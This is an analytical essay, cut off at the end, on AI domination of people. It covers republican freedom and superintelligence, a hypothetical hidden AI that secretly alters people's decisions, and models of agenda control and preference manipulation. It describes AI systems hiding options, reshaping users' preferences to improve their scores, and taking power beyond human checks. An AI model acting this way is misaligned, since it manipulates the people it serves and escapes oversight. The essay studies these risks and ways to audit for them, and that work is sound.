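Pettit's theory of freedom is called republican, after an old tradition of thought about free citizens rather than any modern party. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes his 1997 definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that:

1. he is able to interfere with her,
2. he can do so arbitrarily,
3. his interference would affect some of the choices open to her.

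Interference is arbitrary if the interferer can interfere or not as he pleases, without having to follow what the people affected judge to be their interests. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes an earlier version in which the second condition was "with impunity and at will".

Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", and Simpson (2017) explains the change with an example in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only on a day's notice. If he asks for it tonight and she refuses, she does not dominate him, because she is restricting him on his own terms. She would dominate him if she kept the key for her own reasons, such as spite or even concern for his health.

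Pettit also offers two ways to recognise domination. The first is whether people can more or less effectively contest a decision that does not reflect their interests or ideas. Laws restrict everyone, but in a good democracy they need not dominate, because citizens can challenge them. The second is the "eyeball test", which is whether people can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping. Sparrow takes this test to show whether people feel dominated and, if they perceive their relationships accurately, whether they are.

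Pettit argues that a slave is not free, however kind the master. He builds on Isaiah Berlin, who compared a person's options to doors. Berlin argued that a prisoner can't become free just by losing her wish to leave, so freedom requires that the doors be open whether or not she wants to go through them. Pettit adds that she can't become free by charming the doorkeeper either, because if changing her wishes can't make her free, flattery shouldn't. He concludes that a free person has no doorkeeper who could close the doors with little or no difficulty or penalty.

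The second step is weaker than the first. The door stays locked when the prisoner stops wanting to leave, but it opens when she charms the doorkeeper. We could say that she has gained some freedom by giving up some dignity.

### Responsibility and freedom

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different things. Frankfurt asks why Jones acted, and Black is no part of the explanation. Pettit is concerned with what other people can do to Jones, and Black can do a great deal. Jones can therefore be fully responsible for his action even though Black dominates him. Frankfurt writes of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." The two views would conflict only if responsibility required freedom from domination, which is hard to believe, since a kind master's slave who steals from a neighbour is still to blame for the theft.

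The cases also differ because Black plans to stop Jones from doing anything else, so Jones never had another option. The kind master has the power to interfere but no plan to use it, so a slave who chose differently would have got his way. People who disagree about whether the master's unused power makes the slave less free can therefore agree that Black leaves Jones with less freedom.

Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine, or even natural forces with no purpose, could replace Black without affecting Jones's responsibility. But Pettit thinks of domination as subjection to a will, so a river that would have flooded the other road limits a traveller's options without dominating her. Some philosophers use this point to defend government by algorithm. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no wills and so cannot dominate anyone, though they accept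 that a bank's lending algorithm might transmit the will of the people who made it. This argument hardly applies to the protector god, which plans, hides and chooses when to act.

### A friendly superintelligence as master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every domain, ask how to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not solve the problem, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. A superintelligence could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could stop it, so by Pettit's definition it would dominate people however well it treated them.

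He considers the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary, because it would interfere only in people's interests. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power that follows people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

The AI might instead ask people what they want and then do it, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but he holds that power must be "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens' arguments, and citizens must be able to check a government that fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might listen, but most writers on the subject assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

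The hardest objection for Sparrow concerns an AI built so that it never wants to harm people. He concedes that this idea pushes republican intuitions about liberty "to their limits", but he still thinks the AI would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. He says people would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would count as an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the AI's idea of our interests were slightly wrong.

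Pettit's own theory may leave more room than Sparrow does for an AI's internal limits to protect people's freedom. A master's moral convictions do not free his slave, because the master could abandon them. But Simpson notes that Pettit accepts an inner check if it makes the master unable to interfere, as a phobia can. A jailer with a disabling phobia of keys cannot lock anyone up, and an AI that could not form the wish to harm people might be similar.

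An AI whose phobia made it unable to harm people could still overrule them for what it considered their own good, and Pettit counts that kind of paternalism as domination. To meet his standard, the phobia would have to prevent the AI from interfering except on people's terms, and the AI would have to be unable to cure itself.

### The same argument about God

Luck restates Sparrow's argument in premises, roughly as follows:

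1. We should want to be free.
2. Wanting to be free means wanting nothing to dominate us.
3. A friendly super-AI would dominate us, so if we want nothing to dominate us, we should not want one to exist.
4. Therefore, we should not want a friendly super-AI to exist.

He then replaces the AI with God. Following the philosopher Richard Swinburne, he defines God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being whose goodness follows from these qualities. This God might never have intervened in the world.

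Each of Sparrow's replies seems to apply to God too. God may act only for our good, but so does a benevolent dictator. God may listen to us, but we could not overthrow God, or look God in the eye as an equal. God also cannot want to do evil, and people don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. As Luck points out, most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist.

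Some people will accept that conclusion, but Luck suggests that those who would rather God existed should reject the first premise. In his view, we should want to be *optimally* free, which means having as much freedom as we can while still allowing for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to.

He supports this by comparing two futures. In both, a friendly super-AI helps humanity develop technologies that slowly corrupt people, until they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although its AI dominates people.

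The example shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but it doesn't show that this power should be unchecked. A court that included the aliens might also stop the attack. Luck also stipulates that his dominator interferes only for the right reasons, whereas Sparrow objects that people would have no remedy if it interfered for the wrong ones.

Luck's other comparison is with parents. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children need intimate care, and that removing parents' power to misuse their position would destroy that intimacy. She concludes that parents should have some dominating power over their children, but as little as good care allows. Her argument shows that domination is sometimes worth accepting. The comparison fits adults less well, because they would not grow out of their dependence on a super-AI, and Luck says he is not arguing that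 adults are like children.

Luck and Sparrow disagree less than they first appear to. Luck, who argues for optimal freedom, accepts that a friendly super-AI would reduce people's freedom somewhat, and Sparrow allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become its pets. They differ mainly over how much that loss of freedom matters. Luck is also not particularly confident that a super-AI would be the right kind of dominator.

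### Whether improbable interference counts

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that being under someone's power is enough to make a person unfree. They hold that only prevention does, including prevention that would happen if the person tried to act. They also look at which actions a person can perform in combination. A slave may be able to speak her mind or keep her evenings free, but she can't do both if her master punishes frankness with extra work. Ordinary masters therefore take away much of their slaves' freedom on this view too, and Carter argues that the view leads to the same practical judgements as Pettit's theory.

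The views differ when interference is possible but extremely unlikely. Kramer imagines a gentle giant, stronger and cleverer than all his neighbours, who could rule them but finds the idea repugnant and keeps to himself. Kramer sees no reason to say that the neighbours are less free because the giant exists. Pettit thinks it matters that they depend on the giant's good will, however reliable it is.

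Pettit objects that if freedom depended on the probability of interference, a slave could become freer by grovelling, since this would make interference less likely. Carter and Kramer can answer that she has lost the option of living as she likes without grovelling. This is a good answer, and it explains what is wrong with flattery better than the comparison with a contented prisoner does. It also explains why the giant seems harmless, since nobody has to placate him.

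But their view makes it hard to say how free people would be under a superintelligence. Someone would have to estimate how likely the system is to interfere, and the people under it might have little evidence except its good behaviour so far. Pettit doesn't need this estimate, because he counts the power to interfere as a loss of freedom even if it is never used.

Simpson argues that this standard is too strict for anyone to meet. He imagines a slave living near three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could do it alone. In one version, the first master is eager to attack and the other two refuse. The slave is plainly unfree by Pettit's standard, because he depends on each of those two not changing their minds. In another version, all three are benevolent. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, since he does what he wants only with their joint permission.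 Only the first master's intentions differ between the two versions, and for Pettit good intentions are not enough to make the slave free.

There is always some group of people who could overpower any given individual if they joined forces. Pettit can't dismiss this power, because his own theory depends on it. In his theory, the state protects people from each other, and the people keep the state in check by being ready to resist it together. People who are strong enough together to control a government could also crush any one citizen.

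Pettit could reply that only a single agent with a will can dominate, and that a crowd with no plan to act together is not such an agent. Simpson answers with the example of holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. Together they have the power to save him even before they link arms, although none of them has it alone. A crowd that could form a mob has the same kind of power. Simpson concludes that freedom must rest partly on other people's virtue, as older republicans believed.

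If he is right, everyone is already at somebody's mercy, so being at a superintelligence's mercy cannot by itself be a decisive objection to it. One could answer that a mob has to recruit members, who may refuse or warn the victim, while a superintelligence needs nobody's help. That difference seems important, but the answer assumes that a power is less threatening when it is harder to use, which brings it closer to Carter and Kramer's view.

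### Contesting what nobody can follow

Pettit distinguishes a legitimate government from a benevolent master by whether people can contest its decisions. Rost (2026), who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that contestation loses its meaning when the system in charge far outperforms the people overseeing it. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. Political theorists have taken this ability for granted because rulers have always had roughly the same kind of mind as their subjects.

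Rost compares a superintelligence with a central bank. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials and replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With a superintelligence, the checks would tend to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. The system might also be able to influence the figures the overseers use to judge it.

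He considers a favourable case in which the superintelligence has a limited mandate, at least tries to fulfil it, and needs periodic reauthorisation, and human institutions have a formal right to override it. He still finds that it would have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere. The usual republican remedy is to reform the institution, but here the domination comes from the capability gap, which new rules don't close. He concludes that the problem needs a new theory of what contestation means.

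Rost considers the objection that standards drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn a system that no human can understand. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they were not chosen to guarantee failure. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could meet them. He also counts a gap between overseers and a system as radical once the overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for their checks to work. This makes it partly true by definition that contestation fails across a radical gap, and leaves open which systems are separated from their overseers by such a gap.

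People can also contest some things they do not understand. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can notice that he operated on the wrong knee, or refuse the operation. People could keep this right of refusal even if a system were much more capable than they are, as long as the system respected it and had not shaped what they were inclined to refuse.

### Two versions of the protector god

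In the first case, the hidden AI never acts. Frankfurt's reasoning implies that people deserve the same praise and blame as they would without it. Pettit's definition and Sparrow's argument imply that it dominates them all. Yet they would pass the eyeball test, because they can look each other in the eye and don't know about the AI. The test relies on people's sense of their relationships, and they are unaware of the most unequal one. They also don't fawn on the AI or plan their lives around its moods, except perhaps for a few who suspect that it exists. The only remaining objection is that the AI could interfere, and it is difficult to show what people have lost without repeating that fact.

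For Carter and Kramer, whether people have lost any options would depend on why the AI never acts. If it is waiting, like Black, to stop any general who decides to launch a nuclear attack, and none has yet decided to, then launching one was never an option, although the generals believe it was. If the AI would let people do anything at all, it is closer to the gentle giant, and they have lost nothing. Levy's argument suggests that an AI standing ready to help might give people abilities they would otherwise lack, even if they never used them.

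Now suppose that the AI acts rarely and secretly, and that a general does decide to launch. If the AI makes the missiles fail, he is still responsible for his decision, but he had no control over whether the attack happened. If it instead alters his brain to make him call off the attack, he will probably feel that his conscience stopped him, and historians may praise him for it. On Frankfurt's principle he would not deserve the praise, since he called off the attack only because the AI made him. Another general who changed his mind without the AI's intervention would deserve it fully, but only the AI could tell which general was which.

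For Pettit, people were already unfree before the AI did anything, so its interference does not change his verdict that they are unfree. It does make their position worse, and they cannot contest it because it is secret. Rost's problem about understanding would arise only if the AI revealed itself, because people might then still be unable to judge its decisions.

These people could be freer than we are by Carter and Kramer's measure. They have lost the option of nuclear war, but a war would have taken away far more options, both from the people it killed and from those who survived.

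Luck could approve of each intervention if it was right. Secrecy is harder to justify on his view, because his ideal dominator leaves people as much freedom as possible. An AI that openly prevented the same wars and gave people some way to object would dominate them less. The protector god hides to preserve people's feeling of control, but hiding also takes away their chance to object.

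## Formal models of how a system can steer choices

The protector god could get its way by deciding which options people see and then letting them choose freely. It wouldn't need to disable a missile or alter anyone's brain. This kind of agenda control is simple enough that anyone can calculate how much influence it gives.

### Three holidays out of ten

Suppose a woman would rank ten holidays from 1 (her favourite) to 10 if she saw them all, but a booking assistant shows her only three. She always picks her favourite of those shown. The company behind the assistant earns most from the holiday she would rank fourth, so the assistant shows it with her seventh and ninth, and she books it. The same method works for any holiday with at least two below it in her ranking, so the assistant can get her to book any of her top eight.

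She has some control, and the assistant hasn't lied to her or changed what she likes. A helpful friend might also have given her a list of three, but would have included her favourite.

To do this reliably, the assistant has to know her tastes. If it put the target beside two holidays picked at random, the trick would work only if she liked both of them less. The other nine holidays form 36 possible pairs, of which 15 would work for her fourth choice and only one for her eighth. An assistant that knows her ranking can always get her to pick her eighth choice, but one that knows nothing about her would succeed about 3% of the time.

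Now suppose she can add one of the seven omitted holidays, picked at random. If she ranks the target r-th, a well-chosen list omits all r − 1 holidays she prefers to it, so she abandons the target with probability (r − 1)/7.

| Her rank for the target | Chance she picks it beside two random holidays | Chance she abandons it after adding a random holiday to a well-chosen list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
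| 2 | 78% | 14% |
| 4 | 42% | 43% |
| 6 | 17% | 71% |
| 8 | 3% | 100% |

The extra holiday helps the customer most when the assistant has steered her furthest from her favourite. An inspector could test for this steering by adding randomly chosen holidays that the assistant left out to many customers' lists, then counting how often the customers switch. The inspector would need the full catalogue, and the count would mean little if customers didn't know enough about the added holidays to rank them.

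### Steering a group

An agenda-setter can steer a group without hiding anything from it. Suppose three councillors can fund a library, a pool or a park, but only one of them. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers pool, park, library, and the third prefers park, library, pool. Two of the three prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the park, and two prefer the park to the library. If they vote on two projects at a time, the clerk who sets the order decides the result. To get the library, she puts the pool against the park first, and then the winner against the library. To get the pool, she puts the park against the library first, and then the winner against the pool.

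Changing the voting system does not solve the underlying problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, no procedure can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting certain conditions about people's autonomy and the rationality of their preferences.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American policy research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply the mathematics of group decisions to AI. They describe a decision by its decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle it if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would leave it unable to settle the decision. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive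 coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

They identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. Under human disenfranchisement, people drop out of the decision. If the committee shrinks from five to three because software now does part of its work, two people are enough to decide. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group. If AI systems replace two of the five members, the three remaining people can still win a vote by themselves, but only if they all agree. If another system replaces a third person, the systems can win without any human vote. The committee still has five members and ten minimal coalitions after each replacement, so the change shows only in who belongs to those coalitions.

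Under agenda control, all five members may be human and vote as before, but an AI system chooses which proposals reach them. We would miss this shift in power if we counted only the members' votes. If we also counted the system as a participant, it would belong to every minimal coalition, because no proposal can pass without it. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the mechanisms, since people would not even know about the options the AI had excluded.

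In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This is also true of a jury that must be unanimous, so how worrying the end state is depends on who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux thinks that if AI systems did, people might be unable to recover, because the systems would have to hand power back and people might no longer have the skills to use it. Removing AI from the institutions that had come to rely on it would also be costly.

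Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. The level would depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each area. They also want organisations to check whether they could still restore human decision-making.

Boudreaux suggests looking for warning signs in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks a system's authority covers. He cares more about the trend than about any single reading. A falling override rate is ambiguous, though, because people would also override a system less often if its advice improved. And the woman booking a holiday never overrides anything, since she likes the target best of the options she sees. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human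 decision-making. An audit would probably need something like the inspector's random additions to detect agenda control.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

The booking assistant takes its customer's tastes as given, but a system that learns from its results can also gain by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Inflammatory articles might drive away moderate readers and leave a more uniform audience, or they might change the interests of the readers who stay. Either change would improve the score, even if nobody had intended to affect the readers.

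Whether a system exploits this opportunity depends partly on how its developers train it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learning method behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the method would learn to act on it. They built very simple tests to determine whether an incentive is hidden or revealed.

In one test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, and its score worsens with the square of each error. Within a single round, zero is the best guess for both. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round, so a guess of zero will have no error. Guessing just above 0.5 raises the average squared error on the first number by a little over 0.25, but it can reduce the error on the second by more than that.

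Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, which does not include the later saving. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that has drifted above 0.5 can have a lower error by the time the method compares them, so the method spreads it. Many programs now failed the test, although the researchers had not changed what they scored.

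Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Recommenders that went through population-based training changed their users' interests earlier, faster and further than the others. They also changed the user base more than other recommenders that performed equally well. Because recommendations changed the simulated users by design, the results are evidence about training methods rather than real readers.

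One proposed remedy was to rotate the programs among parallel copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A developer might therefore see a system behave well in testing, adopt a more powerful training method, and unintentionally produce a system that changes its users.

### Which preferences should do the scoring

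*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is difficult for developers to remove the incentive by choosing a better score. The standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions has a fixed reward function, which gives each result a number. In the paper's model, the number also depends on the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. The same result can therefore earn different rewards before and after the change, and somebody has to decide which θ to use when scoring it.

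Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Before the change, Bob would give that material −100. Afterwards, he would give it +100. If leaving Bob alone counts as zero, a system that shows him the material at every step gets these totals:

| Number of steps | Scored by his initial preferences (θ at the start) | Scored by his preferences at each moment (θ at each step) | Scored by his final preferences (θ at the end) |
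|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

The system should leave Bob alone if the outcome is scored by his initial preferences, but should always influence him if it is scored by his final ones, because its influence produced those preferences. If each moment is scored by the preferences Bob has at that moment, the answer depends on how far ahead the system plans. Influencing him lowers the total score by 100 over one step, breaks even over two, and raises it over three or more.

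Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences also causes problems, although it seems safe. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, then by this standard the system should keep him one. If he recovered, it should influence him back, against his current wishes.

Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can even give it reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition should encourage him to write, and keep encouraging him after he becomes miserable.

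Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already make these choices without noticing. A recommender that is rewarded for each click as it happens comes closest to moment-by-moment scoring. A chatbot trained on the ratings people give after reading its answers comes closer to final scoring, which might help explain why such chatbots flatter people. These comparisons are approximate because real training methods don't match any of the formulas exactly.

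Under moment-by-moment scoring, a system that plans only one or two steps ahead has nothing to gain from converting Bob. But short planning encourages clickbait, which raises clicks today and makes people distrust the service later. A system that looks further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also consider a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't change back once altered. They prove that if the altered person would be more satisfied on average in the long run than the original could be, a system with moment-by-moment scoring that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to alter her, because any initial loss eventually becomes small compared with the long-run gain.

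Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing each system with one that does nothing. That inactive system is easy to define in a model but hard to define for a service that millions of people already use. Even with a clear comparison, the scores don't measure whether an influence is good. If a boy hates practising the piano and comes to love it, his teacher's encouragement could get exactly the same scores as the conspiracy material in Bob's example.

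Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find that each either permits bad influence in some cases or is too cautious. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. Under this rule, the system can do nothing in Bob's case, because the original Bob would object to any conspiracy material, and it can do nothing for the reluctant pianist either.

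The model also cannot directly represent a preference about which preferences to have. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could tell the system that he craves the drug, but not that he wants to lose the craving. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest filling it might help capture personal autonomy.

They describe their examples as "proofs of existence" of failures, which is about as much as models of this kind can provide. With the chosen values of +100 and −100, the model shows how a system could gain by converting Bob. It can't show how many people are like Bob or how often a real system converts one. Researchers have to learn that from records of actual use.

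### When the system does what people intend

Mitelut and colleagues argue that people can lose agency to a system that always does what they currently intend, never lies and has no goals of its own. Such a system recommends whatever it expects a person to approve of, given her goals, and its recommendations affect which goals she has later. Simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a system scored on approval does better as her goals become simpler. If the score doesn't account for the options she has stopped considering, she can keep approving of the system's recommendations as those options disappear.

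Simulations support the argument. In the first, a person chooses at random among four actions that pay the same on average, though one pays a small amount every time and another pays 100 once in a hundred times. An AI system watches and estimates which action is best. Because rarer rewards make its estimates fluctuate, it ranks one action first 31% of the time and another 18%, although the person has no reason to prefer either.

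In a later simulation, the value the person places on each option also drifts at random, and she keeps choosing all four options over 10,000 steps. Mitelut and colleagues then let the AI raise the value of whichever option it recommends, by 1/200 the size of the random influence. Her choices gradually concentrate on one option. She also collects more reward than she did without the AI, so this would count as a success if judged by her satisfaction.

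Even such a small nudge can matter if it always favours the same option, because its effects add up while random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes, a value has typically moved by about 100 times the size of one push. If each push comes with a nudge 1/200 as large, the nudges add up to 50 times the size of one push, which can be enough to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

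Mitelut and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the AI work only from the person's original values, but that helped only partly. Setting a fixed limit on how far the AI could shift each value did preserve the options, but they call this result trivial.

The simulated person never gets bored, wants variety or has a friend who recommends something else, any of which could counteract the nudge. Mitelut and colleagues claim that intent-aligned systems will *necessarily* converge on reducing human agency. The simulations don't establish that, because their result depends on leaving out all such influences.

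They also suggest that a system could come to optimise the sense of agency itself. They expect this to be an attractive strategy for a system that learns from approval, because reducing people's control is simpler than solving their increasingly complex problems. For example, people might approve of an assistant's emails more often when it offers two nearly identical drafts to choose between. The two drafts are very easy to produce, whereas real control would let people insist on changes that are hard to make. Training could then favour offering two drafts, creating a placebo control that nobody had designed.

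That seems possible, but the simulations don't test it, because they include options and values and no feelings. The claim depends on how easily such cues mislead people, which would need to be tested in laboratory experiments.

### Losing influence without deception

The models so far involve one person and one system, or a group deciding together. People might also lose influence through ordinary competition between institutions, even if every AI system were honest and nobody's preferences changed. Since 2025, researchers have called this possibility gradual disempowerment.

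The argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give people some of what they want. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less. An organisation that waits for human judgement also begins to look slow and expensive beside a competitor that doesn't, so it has reason to take people out of its decisions. Each time it does, fewer people have the experience to question the next change. In the end, people might keep their votes and formal authority while most real decisions happened elsewhere.

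People can lose the ability to make decisions themselves without anyone lying to them. A city council could publish every decision its planning software made and win praise for its speed, then find ten years later that none of its staff could assess a planning application. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking human participation over time because no single change looks catastrophic.

The argument assumes that AI could replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, and that voters and courts wouldn't use their power to stop this while they still had it. Government support for the many people who don't work, such as pensioners, is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it needed hardly anyone, because pensioners vote and have relatives who work.

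Accurate information can have a similar effect. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which people learn less for themselves when AI gives them good answers. Individual learning also adds to what a community knows, so common knowledge shrinks as people make less effort. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off, but very accurate AI makes them worse off because the loss of common knowledge outweighs the benefit of the answers. Common knowledge lasts only if people keep learning, so the model has a critical threshold, which a community could cross even though everyone in it had good reason to ask the AI.

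### Measuring what people can still do

Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring a system separately on the worthwhile goals that people can still pursue. Their formula adds up the values of these goals after an action, but first applies a penalty factor to any value that has fallen. They want to prevent a large gain on one goal from justifying the complete loss of another.

As written, the formula doesn't do this. If a lost goal is worth zero, multiplying its value by a penalty still gives zero. Suppose two goals are worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 and destroys the other. The total rises from 10 to 12, whatever the penalty. Subtracting an amount based on the size of each loss would fix the problem, but someone would still have to put a value on every goal.

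Empowerment, a measure from information theory, is the greatest amount of information a person's choice of action, A, could carry about the later state of the world, S′. It doesn't require valuing her goals. Formally, it is the channel capacity between A and S′, which is the maximum of their mutual information, I(A; S′), over all probability distributions for A. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits and four give 2.

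Unreliable actions give less empowerment. Two buttons that each work as labeled 90% of the time give about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always worked. A dummy thermostat gives 0 bits of control over the temperature, however many settings it has. Empowerment can therefore distinguish control from the feeling of control, but only for the outcomes someone has chosen to measure. For example, the shop employee's dial would score above zero if the hiss of air counted as part of the state.

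Mitelut and colleagues describe a related 2021 proposal by Franzmeyer and others, in which an AI helper learns to maximise the number of states that another agent can reach, without having to know what that agent wants. This is an advantage over the scoring rules that failed Bob, because the helper is not rewarded for satisfying preferences and so has no direct incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

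Empowerment would also reflect what the booking assistant did, since ten holidays give 3.3 bits and three give 1.6. But the three holidays she would like best give as many bits as the three she would like least. A helper could also raise its score by adding trivial choices, like those of Raz's man in the pit. One person's empowerment can also threaten other people; for example, a general has more of it if his missiles work.

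Mitelut and colleagues accept that counting options is not enough, and want AI systems to increase the options that contribute to people's well-being and long-term agency. Deciding which options those are again requires valuing goals. A measure of available options, even excellent ones, also does not capture how someone came to prefer one of them. In December, Mara could still have played any jazz album in the catalogue, so by this measure the music service had taken nothing from her.

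## Experiments on whether people can tell real control from apparent control

An email assistant that offers two nearly identical drafts gives its user a choice but almost no control over the email, and she may not notice. Psychologists have studied simpler versions of this problem since the 1970s by setting up situations where they know exactly what a participant's action does, then finding out what the participant thinks it does.

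### Choosing between identical tickets

Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) gave the subject its name. She defined an illusion of control as an expectation of succeeding more often than the odds justify, which is narrower than an illusion of agency. In her best-known study, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When later asked what they would sell it for, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket was equally likely to win.

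Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that these prices don't show what the choosers believed about their chances. Someone may ask more for a ticket she picked because it has her favourite player on it, or because she expects to feel worse if she sells it and it wins, without believing that her choice made it more likely to win.

The researchers ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first nine, some participants chose a number, a colour or a chocolate, and others received one at random. Nothing they could see made one option better than another. The researchers asked both groups how likely they were to win or how much they would like the chocolate, or gave them 50 cents and let them bet any part of it. Choosing made no detectable difference to their answers or bets. In one lottery, both groups bet 21 cents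 on average.

These measures might have been too crude to detect an illusion, so the researchers tested them on a lottery in which choosing sometimes helped. The bets did reflect real control. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60% and participants knew which numbers were better, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20.

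The groups differed once the researchers asked for exact probabilities. With three identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average, and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. Langer's illusion could explain this gap, but so could people's existing beliefs. Suppose that 20 people in every 100 believe from the start that the middle box has a 60% chance and the others 20% each, while everyone else gives each box 33.3%. If they can choose, all 20 take the middle box and report 60%. If they receive boxes at random, about a third of the 20 get the middle one, and the 20 reports average 33.3%. The overall average is then 38.7% for choosers and 33.3% for non-choosers, even though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs.

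We can separate these explanations by looking at the box each person thinks most likely to win, whether or not she has it. If choosing creates an illusion, people should rate this box higher after they choose. In the sixteenth experiment, its average rating was 39.9% among people who did not yet have a box, 38.4% among those who had chosen one and 39.7% among those who had received one at random. The seventeenth experiment also found no increase after choosing. Before they had a box, 33% of people in the sixteenth experiment and 26% in the seventeenth rated the boxes unequally, even though the researchers had told them the chances were equal.

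This is strong evidence that choosing does not by itself make people feel luckier. The prizes were small, but that should have made the illusion easier to find, since some earlier research suggested it is more likely at low stakes. Klusowski and colleagues did not test whether competition, familiarity or active involvement can create an illusion. They also can't fully explain why the gap appeared with exact probabilities but not with bets.

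Participants in these experiments could also see how little information they had. By contrast, the person choosing between two drafts may not know what a third would have looked like, and the shop employee had no reason to suspect that her thermostat wasn't connected to anything.

### Settings that are hard to check

Social media users often can't tell whether a setting works, because they don't know what the feed would have shown them without it. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that was supposed to change how popular the posts in their feed were. One version shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often held themselves responsible, even if the control was random.

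This self-blame may matter more than the satisfaction, because a user who concludes that she set the slider wrongly has explained away some of the best evidence that it does nothing.

The effect on satisfaction has proved less reliable. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) considers four reasons why a dummy slider might please people. Users might see the improvement they expect, enjoy clicking, or like having a control even if they don't use it. Shuffling the feed might also make it more interesting, in which case the slider would not really be a dummy.

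The researchers had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. They randomly gave each person one of five versions:

- posts in chronological order, with no setting
- posts in random order, with no setting
- a working popularity slider
- a dummy slider that shuffled the posts
- a button that only swapped the first two threads

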